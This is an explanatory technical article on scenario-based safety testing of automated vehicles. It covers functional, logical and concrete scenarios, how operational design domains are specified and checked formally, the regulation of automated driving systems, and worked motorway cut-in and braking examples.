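# Logical scenarios and operational design domains in testing automated vehicles against safety properties

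## Scenarios, operating conditions and safety properties

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that perform the entire driving task continuously within stated conditions. SAE International, an engineering society, defines a scale of driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5 and uses the term ADS for Levels 3 and above. Cruise control and lane-keeping aids fall below Level 3 because they handle only part of the task while a human drives. Scenario-based testing is a leading method of checking whether an ADS is safe enough to release. Engineers describe a kind of traffic encounter, set numerical ranges for its details, and run selected instances of it in simulation, on a proving ground or on public roads. In each run, they check whether the vehicle under test, called the ego vehicle, met a stated safety requirement.

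The vocabulary comes from definitions that engineers at the Technical University of Braunschweig published in 2015. A scene is a snapshot of the road, the objects and people on it, and the relations among them. A scenario is a sequence of scenes that starts from an initial scene and lasts for some time. Steimle, Menzel and Maurer adopt both definitions, with one small change of wording, in *Toward a Consistent Taxonomy for Scenario-Based Development and Test Approaches* (2021). ISO's vocabulary standard, ISO 34501, *Road vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2022), also defines a scenario as a sequence of scenes. In its example, a pedestrian starts the scenario by stepping into the street, and the ego vehicle should slow to a stop and wait until the pedestrian has reached the other side.

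### A cut-in in words, ranges and values

In a cut-in, another vehicle moves from the next lane into the lane ahead of the ego vehicle. *Hi-Drive Driving Scenario Concept* (Sonntag, Weber and colleagues, 2023), a catalogue for a European research project, separates cut-ins that lead to a rear-end conflict from those that lead to a sideswipe. An engineer might describe the rear-end kind by saying that the ego vehicle is driving in its lane on a motorway when a slower car from the next lane moves in ahead of it and then brakes. A description in words like this is a functional scenario.

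A simulator cannot run that sentence because it does not specify how fast the vehicles travel, how close they are or how hard the other car brakes. Six parameters supply these details. The encounter is a logical scenario when each parameter has a range, and a concrete scenario when each has a single value. The figures below are illustrative.

| Parameter | Range in the logical scenario | Value in one concrete scenario |
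|---|---|---|
| Speed of the ego vehicle | 60–130 km/h | 110 km/h |
| Speed of the cutting-in car | 40–120 km/h | 80 km/h |
| Gap between them when the lane change begins | 5–80 m | 25 m |
| Sideways speed of the cutting-in car | 0.3–2.0 m/s | 1.0 m/s |
| Braking of the cutting-in car once it is in the lane | 0–6 m/s² | 2 m/s² |
| Friction coefficient of the road surface | 0.4–0.9 | 0.8 |

The ranges alone allow combinations that make no sense, so a logical scenario may also include constraints. In this example, the cutting-in car must be slower than the ego vehicle, as stated in the verbal description. Its braking deceleration also cannot exceed roughly the friction coefficient times 9.8 m/s². With a coefficient of 0.4, the limit is 3.9 m/s², so braking at 6 m/s² would be physically impossible. The parameter space consists of all combinations within the ranges that satisfy the constraints.

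The concrete scenario in the last column is already demanding. The ego vehicle gains on the other car at 30 km/h (8.3 m/s) and would close the 25 m gap in three seconds. The other car needs three and a half seconds to move across a lane 3.5 m wide, so an ego vehicle that waited for the lane change to finish would hit it. Steady braking at 1.4 m/s² from the start would just avoid a collision if the other car held its speed. A system that takes one second to recognise the manoeuvre has under 17 m left and needs to brake at about 2.1 m/s², or harder once the other car also brakes.

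The three levels come from *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer, 2018). A functional scenario describes the road users and their relations "on a semantic level", in a consistent vocabulary that suits the use case. A logical scenario represents them "with the help of parameter ranges in the state space", which is the set of physical variables, such as position and speed, that describe the situation. A logical scenario needs a formal notation, and it may add probability distributions, correlations or numeric conditions. A concrete scenario has "concrete values for each parameter in the state space".

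Menzel and colleagues give an example that they first describe in words, in which a car follows a truck through a curve in the right lane of a two-lane motorway. To reach the logical level, they assign parameters to every term. "Two-lane motorway" becomes two lane widths, each between 2.5 and 3.75 m, and "curve" becomes a radius between 300 and 900 m. The vehicles become two positions along the lane, with ranges 100 m long, and "follows" becomes the condition that the truck's position is greater than the car's. One concrete scenario has lanes 3 m wide, a radius of 500 m, the truck at 80 m and the car at 60 m.

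The list is deliberately short, and a real description of the truck might include its dimensions, weight and engine power. The example also omits speeds, so a car parked 20 m behind a parked truck would satisfy it, even though the car is not following the truck. Turning a verbal description into parameters therefore requires judgement, and later tests will not vary any parameter that the engineer leaves out.

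A gap in the definition of a concrete scenario has caused some confusion since. Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues (2025), in *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving*, point out that it could mean the starting conditions of an encounter or the complete course of events, with every vehicle's path from beginning to end. The difference matters because the ego vehicle's reaction is not among the six values of the cut-in. Two versions of the driving software can start from identical values and end differently, one behind the other car and one in its boot. Neurohr and colleagues resolve this by treating a logical scenario as a function

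L: X → C,

where X is the parameter space (six-dimensional for the cut-in) and C is the set of complete courses of events. The function exists only once the behaviour of every vehicle, including the ego vehicle, is fixed. A tester chooses a point in X, and the system under test helps to determine what comes out. Testing therefore needs the term in its first sense, as a set of starting values and instructions for the other road users.

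Terminology still varies. *Scene Graph-based Driving Scenario Extraction for Automotive Egocentric Datasets* (2026) uses the three levels unchanged. *Scenario-Based Safety Assessment Framework for Automated Vehicles* (2021) uses "scenario" only for quantitative descriptions and calls qualitative ones "scenario classes". In *Assessing the Quality of Concrete Scenarios Generated from Scenario Classes* (2026), a scenario class can be as broad as heavy rain.

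### Why one description was not enough

Menzel and colleagues arrived at three levels by working through ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, and asking what each stage of development needs from a scenario. Early on, experts meet to identify hazards and to rate how often a situation occurs, how severe the harm could be and whether people could still control it. They do this in natural language because a list of state variables, though more precise, would be harder to discuss.

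The next step is to write measurable requirements. Engineers must turn "keep a safe distance" into a distance in metres and specify the speeds, gaps and road surfaces for which it applies, as ranges that software can process. A test run needs a single value for each parameter so that it can be repeated. Menzel and colleagues show that these demands conflict, because one description cannot be both readable prose and compact machine-readable data, or both leave a value open and fix it. Three linked descriptions, one in prose, one with ranges and one with fixed values, avoid the conflict and let an engineer trace a failed run back to the hazard that prompted it.

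One functional scenario can yield several logical scenarios, and a logical scenario with continuous parameter ranges contains infinitely many concrete ones.

### Operating conditions, safety properties and test cases

The operational design domain (ODD) of an ADS is the set of operating conditions it is designed for. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021) quotes the standard definition in full, which includes environmental, geographical and time-of-day restrictions and the presence or absence of particular traffic or road features. Published taxonomies help engineers list these conditions. For example, the ODD of a motorway system might be divided carriageways at up to 130 km/h, by day or night, on dry or wet surfaces without snow or ice. This ODD would determine the maximum ego speed and minimum friction in the cut-in scenario.

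A safety property is a statement that must hold throughout a run. For the cut-in, the property is that the ego vehicle never touches the other car, so a single moment of contact violates it.

A concrete scenario becomes a test case when someone adds the expected behaviour and a rule for passing or failing. In a cut-in, for example, the ego vehicle should slow down and settle in behind the other car, and the run passes if the distance between them stays above zero until it has done so. Steimle and colleagues insist on keeping the rule separate from the scenario, which lets engineers judge the same scenario by different criteria. In their account, a criterion combines a formula for computing a metric from the recorded data, a threshold or scale, and the period during which it applies. For example, a rule about the braking of an adaptive cruise control makes sense only while the cruise control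 is switched on.

They also advise against the phrase "test scenario", because some authors include the pass rule in it and others don't. ISO still uses the phrase, and allows a test scenario to include success criteria. Under a newer standard, ISO 34505, a test case should have an identifier, an objective, concrete inputs, execution steps, a target platform and an expected result, according to iTeh Standards' *Road vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems*.

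### From distance driven to scenarios

Manufacturers traditionally showed that a driver assistance system was safe by driving it for many test kilometres. Menzel and colleagues reject this approach for higher levels of automation as economically unacceptable, because serious crashes are so rare that a statistical proof would require too much driving. Wachenfeld and Winner called this problem an "approval trap". The alternative is to vary the encounters deliberately. Most motorway kilometres pass without incident, but a simulator can produce a close cut-in on demand and repeat it with the gap a metre shorter.

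One drawback of moving from road tests to a scenario catalogue is that somebody has to think of each situation first. Test drivers on public roads also meet situations that nobody thought of, roughly as often as they occur there. Menzel and colleagues recognised a related weakness in the existing techniques for picking representative values from the parameter ranges, which were systematic but provided no way to determine meaningful test coverage.

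Who introduced the method depends on what one counts as its start. *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with RoadLogic* (2026) credits PEGASUS, a publicly funded German project on validating automated driving, but the Braunschweig group contributed earlier. Schuldt and colleagues there published a systematic way of generating test cases for driver assistance in 2013. The definitions of scene and scenario followed in 2015, and a German version of the three levels appeared in 2017. Menzel and colleagues thank the members of PEGASUS for discussions, so the two efforts were connected.

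PEGASUS and the European project ENABLE-S3 did much to spread the practice. According to Neurohr and colleagues, the company VIRES promoted OpenSCENARIO, a machine-readable format for concrete scenarios, within these projects, and the standards body ASAM later took it over. Version 1.1 added parameter ranges, which allowed the format to express logical scenarios. It left out relations between parameters, such as one car being slower than another, because practitioners had not adopted that part of the definition. ISO 34501 followed in 2022 with four levels of scenario. Its "abstract" level, between the functional and logical levels, states formal constraints on what happens.

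### Who writes, runs and judges the tests

Manufacturers and their suppliers write many of the scenarios, and research projects and standards bodies supply others. For instance, one car manufacturer wrote logical scenarios in OpenSCENARIO for an automated lane-keeping system, starting from the text of a UN regulation. Manufacturers also run most of the tests, but who judges the results depends on the country.

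In June 2026 the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted the first global rules for ADSs. Manufacturers must demonstrate safe design and compliance with traffic rules through simulation, track tests and real-world trials, according to UN News's *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). One version of the rules is a UN Regulation for countries where an authority approves a vehicle type before sale. It is not yet in force. A United Nations notice (2026) gave the contracting parties six months from 30 July to object, and the regulation fails if more than a fifth of them do. The other version is a Global Technical Regulation. The United States and other parties to a separate agreement may build it into their own law or decline with a written explanation, according to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road safety agency.

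The co-chair of the drafting group told the forum that both versions rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, monitoring in service and a safety case than on strict test methods and pass or fail criteria (session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough. The assessor can still run confirmatory tests. Under an April proposal from the European Commission, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the assessor would derive these tests from the ADS feature, its ODD and the scenarios in the safety case. A manufacturer that describes its ODD carelessly would then weaken the assessor's tests as well as its own.

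In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards that do not explicitly address driverless systems, and the states decide who may operate on their roads. Ahsan, Al Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *National and State-Level Approaches to Automated Vehicle Certification*, reviewed ten jurisdictions and found that requirements vary widely. Georgia and North Carolina require little beyond registration, insurance and compliance with existing law. Arizona and Washington also require a plan for dealing with the police, self-certification through an official channel and reporting. California, Pennsylvania, Texas and the District of Columbia require permission first. California ties that permission to the ODD, while Texas does not define an ODD. Where no authority reviews the evidence in advance, the same company can write the scenarios, run them and judge the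 results.

Engineers first write down the operational design domain (ODD), because it limits the encounters and parameter values they need to consider. They then specify the logical scenario, set its parameter ranges and probabilities, and turn the safety property into a rule that a computer can apply to a recorded run. No finite set of tests can cover every value in the ranges, so they choose which concrete scenarios to run and work out what the results imply for the rest. Neither they nor an assessor can say how much of the ODD the tests have covered until these steps are complete.

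## Writing down the operational design domain

A written ODD should let anyone decide, for any situation on the road, whether the ADS has to handle it. Engineers write one by listing the relevant attributes of the driving environment and giving each a range or a list of permitted values. They then state how the attributes depend on one another and combine these constraints into a rule that returns yes or no.

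Khastgir's *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (2020) sets out PAS 1883, a British list of attributes to start from. PAS 1883 informed the international standard ISO 34503, published as ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023). The British Standards Institution (BSI) has since rewritten PAS 1883 as a guide to applying the ISO standard, according to its *Operational design domain* (2025).

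### Attributes and permitted values

Both standards sort the attributes into three groups. Scenery is whatever stays in place, such as roads, junctions, signs and tunnels. A lifting bridge counts as scenery because its location never changes, even though it opens and closes. Environmental conditions are weather, airborne particles, light and connectivity (the radio links and positioning signals that some vehicles rely on). Dynamic elements are the other road users and the ego vehicle itself.

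An ODD needs measurable limits as well as named attributes, because "light rain" means different things to different people. Khastgir suggests calling rain light below 2.5 mm/h, moderate up to 7.6 mm/h, heavy up to 50 mm/h, and a cloudburst above 100 mm/h. Rain can change within seconds and over tens of metres, so a gauge that averages over a minute may show a modest value while the car drives through a much heavier burst. PAS 1883 therefore requires an ODD to state the period and area over which each rainfall figure is measured. Wind needs both an average speed over some minutes and a gust speed. For light, day is above 2,000 lux and night is below 1 lux, with a wide band of dusk and street lighting between them.

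ISO lets the manufacturer set the limits and expects them to widen or narrow during development. Other parties can write an ODD too. A city council might include one in a procurement specification to tell bidders what conditions a shuttle must handle on the city's streets.

### Road topology and road geometry

Road topology is how pieces of road connect, including how many lanes there are, which of them merge, and whether two roads meet at a roundabout or a crossroads. These values are discrete, so an engineer can go through them one at a time. Road geometry is the shape of the pieces, such as curve radius, lane width and gradient, and each of these needs a range because it varies continuously. The standards do not separate topology from geometry. For example, PAS 1883 lists the number of lanes and their dimensions under the same heading.

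Topology and geometry are worth separating because topology determines which encounters can happen at all. A cut-in needs two lanes running the same way. A slip road joining the motorway can add a different encounter, in which a car has to move over before its own lane runs out. Tightening a bend's radius from 900 m to 800 m only makes the same encounter slightly harder. The simplest approach is usually to write one logical scenario for each layout and treat geometry as parameters within it. Two, three or four lanes, each with or without a slip road, make six layouts.

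Radius is an awkward measure for bends because a straight road has an infinite radius. Its reciprocal, curvature, is zero on a straight road and 0.002 per metre on a bend with a radius of 500 m. The two are easy to confuse. A sample ODD in PAS 1883 allows curves with a "radius of curvature" below 1/500 m, which taken literally means bends with a radius of less than 2 mm. The intended limit was presumably a curvature below 1/500 per metre, which means a radius above 500 m.

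### Dependencies between attributes

A list of ranges limits each attribute independently of the others. In ISO's example, an ADS may drive at up to 70 km/h in dry weather and up to 40 km/h in rain. A speed of 60 km/h and rain are each acceptable, but not together.

Khastgir warns that a checklist may fail to capture exceptions that depend on a combination of conditions. His sample checklist marks motorways "yes", but the version written in sentences excludes them in rainfall. An operator with only the checklist could therefore send the vehicle onto a motorway in the rain.

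Khastgir's department at the University of Warwick, WMG, returned to the subject in April 2026 in comments on draft guidance for the UN's rules on automated driving. WMG's *ADS guidance and interpretation: ODD-related terminology* (2026) proposed wording to clarify that dependencies hold between the values of attributes as well as between the attributes themselves. For example, 130 km/h may be safe in drizzle but dangerous in a downpour, so whoever writes the ODD has to state the rainfall at which the lower speed limit starts, not just that speed depends on rain.

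Other dependencies are facts of nature. Heavy rain wets an open road, so no test needs to combine heavy rain with a dry surface. But a vehicle can drive too fast in the rain, so the ADS has to detect and avoid that combination.

### A motorway ODD with six attributes

The motorway system from the cut-in example might have the following ODD. The last three columns describe situations to check against it, and all figures are illustrative.

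| Attribute | Permitted values | Dry road | Downpour | Moderate rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road type | Motorway with divided carriageways | Motorway | Motorway | Motorway |
| Lanes in the direction of travel | 2, 3 or 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Curve radius | 500 m or more | 1,500 m | 800 m | 1,500 m |
| Rainfall | 0–7.6 mm/h | 0 mm/h | 12 mm/h | 5 mm/h |
| Road surface | Dry or wet, without snow or ice | Dry | Wet | Wet |
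| Speed of the ego vehicle | 0–130 km/h | 120 km/h | 70 km/h | 120 km/h |
| **All six ranges met?** | | Yes | No | Yes |
| **Inside the ODD?** | | Yes | No | No |

Two dependencies complete the ODD. Above 2.5 mm/h of rain, the ego vehicle may drive at no more than 80 km/h. In bends, its sideways acceleration, v²/r for speed v and radius r, may not exceed 2 m/s². This limit takes effect only in bends tighter than about 650 m, and at 500 m it holds the vehicle to 114 km/h. The complete rule is then:

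inside = (road type is motorway) and (lanes are 2, 3 or 4) and (r ≥ 500 m) and (rain ≤ 7.6 mm/h) and (surface is dry or wet) and (v ≤ 130 km/h) and (rain ≤ 2.5 mm/h or v ≤ 80 km/h) and (v²/r ≤ 2 m/s²).

The downpour is outside the ODD at any speed, because 12 mm/h exceeds the rainfall limit. The drive in moderate rain is within every range and fails only because 120 km/h is too fast for 5 mm/h of rain. In that case the vehicle can return to the ODD by slowing to 80 km/h, since speed is the one attribute in the table that it directly controls. The ranges alone would make this ODD much too large, because the rain dependency removes about a quarter of the area of the rectangle formed by the rainfall and speed ranges.

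Writing out the rule also shows that it permits 130 km/h just after a shower, when rainfall is zero but the road is still wet. With the lowest friction in the cut-in scenario, the vehicle would need 166 m to stop from that speed, compared with 63 m from 80 km/h. If engineers added the rain limit because of poor grip, they should have tied it to the road surface. If they added it because raindrops blur the camera image, the rule may be right as it stands. It therefore helps to record the reason beside each dependency.

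### The ODD as a subset of all operating conditions

Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, puts this procedure into mathematical form. Each attribute has a set D of possible values. Road type, for instance, might be motorway, regional or rural. The operational domain (OD) consists of every combination of values:

OD = D₁ × D₂ × … × Dₙ.

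A specification is a finite collection of statements, such as "road type = motorway", joined by "and" and "not". The ODD is the part of the operational domain for which the specification is true:

ODD = {s ∈ OD : Spec(s) = true}.

Each s is one complete situation, like a column of the motorway table. The set of situations may be infinite even when its specification is short. Shakeri also objects to the standards calling their lists ODD taxonomies, because the attributes describe operating conditions in general, whereas an ODD belongs to one particular system and changes with its sensors.

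Formal notation makes small slips visible. Shakeri describes an example system in English as operating on motorways without pedestrians at speeds "up to" 60 km/h, but the formula requires a speed below 60 km/h, so a car travelling at exactly 60 km/h fits the English description but not the formula.

Shakeri leaves conditional statements to future work, but the notation can already express the rain dependency by excluding the combination of rain above 2.5 mm/h and speed above 80 km/h. It cannot express the limit on v²/r in bends, because every statement compares one attribute with a fixed value and v²/r combines two attributes.

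ISO adds two more terms. The target operational domain is the set of conditions where an operator intends to use the vehicle, and the current operational domain is the set of conditions around it at this moment. The *MIRA AV Safety and Security Full Report* (2023), from the British engineering company HORIBA MIRA, proposes that the target domain identify the actual route or area. Some parts of a safety case, such as a review of dangerous stretches, hold only for that place. The motorway ODD excludes snow, so if the chosen motorway gets snow on a few days each winter, the operator needs a plan for those days.

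### Machine-readable forms

ASAM released version 1.0.0 of OpenODD, its common format for ODDs, in April 2025 (ASAM, 2025). The format has rules for including and excluding conditions. Engineers can store an ODD as a table, as structured text or in a version of the OpenSCENARIO language, and translate between these forms. At an ASAM seminar in 2026, a Volkswagen engineer described the company's use of OpenODD, according to ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International.

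*Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) turns the attributes of ISO 34503 into a template with built-in checks, written in Pkl, a language Apple developed for configuration files. Lane width must lie between 2.7 and 3.2 m and defaults to 2.7 m. The direction of travel has no default, so the user has to choose left or right. When the template allowed a speed limit of at most 30, the program rejected a file that set it to 31. Skoglund and colleagues set eight criteria for a good format and judge that Pkl meets five. It only partly meets the other three, which concern readability for reviewers, the management of safety requirements and support for running tests.

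The template's checks catch errors in the document, but deciding whether a given situation lies inside the ODD takes a different tool. *VeriODD* (Rafie, Schindler and Rausch, 2025) translates the ODD and a description of the situation into logic and passes both to a solver, a program that searches for values that make a set of statements true together. In the paper's example, a parking system needs a curved parking lot longer than 12 m. The ODD excludes lots that have a puddle or snow and also lie on the shoulder or partly in the lane. A curved, snow-covered lot 13 m long on the shoulder meets the shape and length requirements, but the solver rejects it because the exclusion applies.

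Snow alone would not have caused a rejection, because the exclusion also requires one of the two bad locations. If the author had meant to exclude all snow, the solver would have applied the faulty rule without warning. A solver can detect an ODD so contradictory that no situation satisfies it, but people still have to check that the rule matches what they intended. The method is fast enough for large sets of scenarios. Rafie and colleagues checked up to 5,000 situations against ODDs with 6 and with 1,000 variables, and the running time grew roughly in proportion to the number of situations.

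### Whether the behaviour of other traffic belongs in the ODD

The motorway ODD limits only two of the six cut-in parameters, the ego vehicle's speed and the friction. The remaining four describe what the other car does, and specialists disagree about whether an ODD should include limits on them.

PAS 1883 leaves out the behaviour of other road users. Under traffic, Khastgir lists density, volume, flow rate, the types of road user and the presence of special vehicles such as ambulances. Speed appears only for the ego vehicle. ISO likewise treats other road users' behaviour as part of the scenario, and BSI has a separate taxonomy for behaviour. In another comment on the UN guidance, WMG's *ADS guidance and interpretation: Behaviours and ODD in safety cases* (2026) called one sentence factually incorrect because an ODD does not define traffic behaviour, and proposed adding traffic behaviour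 as a separate item. This agreement shows less consensus than it seems to, because Khastgir works at WMG and his specification fed into the ISO standard.

Formal work often uses the term more broadly. Shakeri counts traffic conditions as part of the operational domain, and "braking of the car ahead" could be treated mathematically as one more attribute. Zhao, Yurtsever and colleagues (2022), in *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment*, suggest dividing the number of tests verified as safe by the minimum number that the ODD requires. Calculating that minimum requires knowing how other vehicles may move, so the ODD must include this information or it must come from elsewhere.

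Shinde, Hajieghrary and Hurtado (2026), in *From Operational Design Domain to Action*, take an intermediate position. They describe the ODD with a six-layer model from PEGASUS, in which moving objects form one layer. But they argue that an ODD specifies where an ADS may operate but not what it must be able to do there. They therefore list 21 behaviours, including the response to a cut-in, and combine them with the ODD to produce scenarios.

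The narrower definition is better for safety approval. If a manufacturer could write into its ODD that other vehicles brake at no more than 4 m/s², it could dismiss a crash behind a car that braked harder as outside the domain. The limit would also be useless on the road, because the ADS would detect that the car ahead had exceeded the limit only when the danger was already present.

Even so, the boundary is less sharp than WMG's comment suggests. Traffic flow equals density multiplied by average speed, so limits on flow and density also restrict the average speed of other vehicles. If a lane carries 1,500 vehicles an hour at a density of 50 vehicles per kilometre, their average speed is 30 km/h. An ADS built for traffic jams needs limits like these.

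The types of road user raise the same difficulty as braking. Shakeri's example excludes pedestrians, and the law keeps them off motorways, but a driver whose car has broken down may be walking along the hard shoulder. A manufacturer could use that exclusion as an excuse too. A workable division is to put general traffic conditions in the ODD and individual behaviour, including the stranded driver's, in the scenarios. Engineers can then take the ranges for that behaviour from traffic data.

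### Conditions the vehicle cannot sense

An ADS can stay within a limit only if it can detect when it has crossed that limit. Shakeri gives the example of smoke, for which a vehicle may have no detector. Snowfall is also difficult because PAS 1883 grades it by how far a person can see: more than 1 km in light snow and less than 500 m in heavy snow. Khastgir points out that this measure applies directly only to sensors that work at visible wavelengths, so a radar has no equivalent reading.

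EU law requires fully automated vehicles to recognise the limits of their operational design domain. The original text of the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) requires the ADS to recognise conditions including precipitation, time of day, light intensity, fog, lane markings, road category and, where applicable, geographical area.

A missing reading can also make the solver wrongly report that a situation is inside the ODD. A tool like VeriODD looks for any set of values that satisfies the ODD, so it can fill in an unknown attribute with whatever value meets the conditions. If nobody enters the surface condition of the parking lot, the solver can set it to dry. It is safer to check whether the situation could lie outside the ODD, given the sensor readings, and to treat it as outside if it could.

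If the vehicle has no suitable sensor for a condition, engineers can base the limit on something it does measure, or get the value from roadside equipment by radio. During trials, a safety operator can watch for the condition instead.

### Unstated defaults

The motorway ODD does not mention light or fog, so it is unclear whether the vehicle may drive on a foggy night. Under what Shakeri calls the permissive assumption, an attribute the author leaves out may take any value, so the vehicle could drive through thick fog at 130 km/h. Skoglund and colleagues take the restrictive approach, in which the ODD includes only what the author explicitly lists, which would rule out driving at night or in fog. Neither approach gives the right result for an engineer who wants to allow darkness but exclude fog.

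Under ISO 34503's own defaults, selecting a general attribute includes everything beneath it, so "rainfall" without a figure includes cloudbursts. Naming a zone also includes everything in it that the author doesn't exclude, which could bring in a level crossing that nobody had thought about. Templates like the one in Pkl add another risk, because an author who never considers lane width will still have declared a value of 2.7 m. The remedy is simple but tedious, since the author has to state which convention applies and mark every attribute on the list, even those with no restriction.

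### Leaving the ODD

Weather and roads change during a journey, so an ADS with a limited ODD will sometimes reach its boundary. ISO describes three responses. The ADS can ask a user who is ready to drive to take over, switch to a mode with reduced performance, or carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre, which brings the vehicle to a stable stop. The European Commission's 2022 text requires fully automated vehicles to anticipate exits from the ODD and to perform a minimal risk manoeuvre when they reach its boundary. They should stop in the safest possible place and aim to brake at no more than 4 m/s².

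At that rate, a vehicle travelling at 130 km/h takes nine seconds and 163 m to stop. If it detects the ODD boundary only on reaching it, it spends those nine seconds in conditions that its designers excluded. In the motorway example, slowing from 130 to 80 km/h at a gentle 2 m/s² still takes seven seconds, so a sudden shower can put the vehicle outside its ODD even if it responds correctly.

One solution is for the ADS to slow down early, based on forecasts or the view down the road. Another is to add a time allowance to the limit. ISO gives the example of an ODD that allows up to two minutes of heavy rain. A grace period of ten seconds would cover the slowdown in the motorway example, but the ADS would then have to drive safely at high speed in moderate rain for those ten seconds, and the manufacturer would have to test this.

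ISO calls for tests inside the ODD, across its boundary and outside it. For the motorway system, engineers could run the cut-in while rainfall climbs past 2.5 mm/h, so that the other car moves into the lane just as the ego vehicle slows from 130 to 80 km/h. They should also try to switch the system on in snow and check that it stays off.

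## Specifying a logical scenario: following, lane changing and pedestrian crossing

An ODD defines the roads, weather and speeds to test in, but engineers still have to describe what the other road users do there. To write a logical scenario, they specify the road, name the actors, put the events in order, choose the parameters, add constraints, and then check that every permitted combination of values is physically possible.

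### The cut-in, step by step

The road is a straight, level, dry motorway with two lanes in the direction of travel and a friction coefficient of 0.8. Traffic drives on the right. The actors are the ego vehicle, which is overtaking in the left lane, and a slower car in the right lane. At first both hold their speed. The slower car then moves into the left lane ahead of the ego vehicle. Once it is in the middle of that lane, it brakes at a constant rate until it stops. The run ends after 30 seconds, or earlier if both vehicles are stationary. The script does not control the ego vehicle after the start, because the ADS drives it.

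That leaves six parameters. The ranges here are illustrative; in practice engineers take them from traffic data, accident records and regulations.

| Parameter | Unit | Range | Concrete instance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of the ego vehicle at the start | km/h | 60–130 | 110 |
| Amount by which the other car is slower | km/h | 0–60 | 30 |
| Gap when the lane change begins | m | 5–80 | 25 |
| Average sideways speed of the other car | m/s | 0.5–2 | 1 |
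| Lane width | m | 3.5–3.75 | 3.5 |
| Braking of the other car after the lane change | m/s² | 0–6 | 2 |

The only constraint is that the other car must travel at 20 km/h or more when it changes lanes. With the ego vehicle at 60 km/h, the speed difference can therefore be at most 40 km/h.

An earlier draft of this cut-in let the friction vary and gave the other car its own speed range. The other car was faster than the ego vehicle in about a third of the speed combinations, so the engineer had to discard them. With the speed difference as the parameter, the constraint removes only about 5 per cent.

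A worse problem with varying the friction was that the draft permitted lane changes no car could perform. To cross a lane of width w at an average sideways speed u, a car has to speed up sideways over the first half and slow down over the second, which takes a sideways acceleration of 4u²/w. For u = 2 m/s and w = 3.5 m, that is 4.6 m/s², more than the 3.9 m/s² available on the slipperiest road in the draft. Fixing friction at 0.8 raises the limit to 7.8 m/s², enough for every lane change in the table. Wet roads need a second logical scenario with lower limits on sideways speed and braking.

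The ranges allow infinitely many combinations, but the engineer only has to check the one with the highest sideways speed and the narrowest lane, because sideways acceleration always rises with sideways speed and falls with lane width. Some permitted combinations are possible but strange. For example, a car travelling at 20 km/h that crosses the lane at an average of 2 m/s would have to point more than 45 degrees away from the direction of the road halfway through. Giving such cases a low probability is usually better than adding another hard limit.

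Each parameter also needs a definition that two engineers would apply in the same way. *Testing Scenario Library Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles, Part II* (2019) measures the gap from the rear bumper of the car in front to the front bumper of the ego vehicle. The start of the lane change is harder to define. In the concrete instance, a car 1.8 m wide reaches the lane marking about 1.2 seconds after it begins to move sideways, and the gap shrinks from 25 m to 15 m in that time. Hungar (2018), in *Formalizing scenarios for safety testing of automated driving functions*, counts the cut-in from when the car crosses the marking, so the gap at the start of the cut-in would be 15 m.

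### The parameter space as a box

Hauer and Holzmüller (2019), in *Szenario-Optimierung für die Absicherung von automatisierten und autonomen Fahrsystemen*, define a logical scenario as a triple (D, V, I). D is the fixed content, V is a list of n variables, and I gives each variable an interval. The intervals span a box in n dimensions,

A = I₁ × I₂ × … × Iₙ ⊂ ℝⁿ,

and each point in the box is a concrete scenario. *On-Demand Scenario Generation for Testing Automated Driving Systems* (2025) uses much the same definition, without the fixed content. For the cut-in,

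A = [60, 130] × [0, 60] × [5, 80] × [0.5, 2] × [3.5, 3.75] × [0, 6].

The triple has no place for constraints, so the cut-in needs one more line. If x₁ is the ego vehicle's speed and x₂ the speed difference, the parameter space is

X = {x ∈ A : x₁ − x₂ ≥ 20}.

In an example from ASAM's *Scenario abstraction*, parameter ranges without constraints between them allow an impossible combination. A car drives for 24 seconds. It starts 25–60 m along the road at 0–20 km/h and ends 150–350 m along it at 40–80 km/h. A car that accelerates steadily from 0 to 40 km/h covers 133 m in that time, so it cannot get from 25 m to 350 m. ASAM acknowledges that a logical scenario may contain infeasible combinations like this one.

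Hauer and Holzmüller advise engineers to keep the number of variables constant and as small as possible, because a simple space is easier to search, but not to fix so much that they exclude scenarios that could occur. Lane width is the weakest of the six parameters by that standard, because varying it across its whole range changes the duration of the lane change by only 7 per cent.

*Testing Scenario Library Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles, Part II* describes the cut-in with only two parameters, the gap and the rate at which it changes, and assumes that the other car holds its speed afterwards. *Few-Shot Scenario Testing for Autonomous Vehicles Based on Neighborhood Coverage and Similarity* (2024) uses the same two parameters. This simplification is sound as long as the other car does hold its speed. The ego vehicle then has to brake at Δv²/2g to avoid a collision, where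 Δv is the speed difference and g the gap, and its own speed does not matter. If the other car brakes to a standstill, the two parameters are not enough, because the ego vehicle has to lose all its speed and 130 km/h is far more dangerous than 60 km/h.

### Following a vehicle that brakes

In this scenario the ego vehicle follows another car in its lane on the same dry motorway, with both initially travelling at the same speed. The car in front brakes at a constant rate and then holds its new speed.

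| Parameter | Unit | Range | Concrete instance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of both vehicles at the start | km/h | 60–130 | 108 |
| Time gap when braking begins | s | 0.8–3 | 1.5 |
| Braking of the car in front | m/s² | 1–7 | 5 |
| Speed at which it stops braking | km/h | 0–100 | 36 |

The constraint is that the final speed must be below the starting speed. The time gap is the distance divided by the speed, so 1.5 seconds at 108 km/h (30 m/s) is 45 m. A range in metres would be less useful, since 20 m is a reasonable distance in slow traffic but dangerously short at 130 km/h.

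In the concrete instance, the car in front brakes for four seconds. An ego vehicle that reacts after one second has to brake at about 3.1 m/s² to avoid hitting it.

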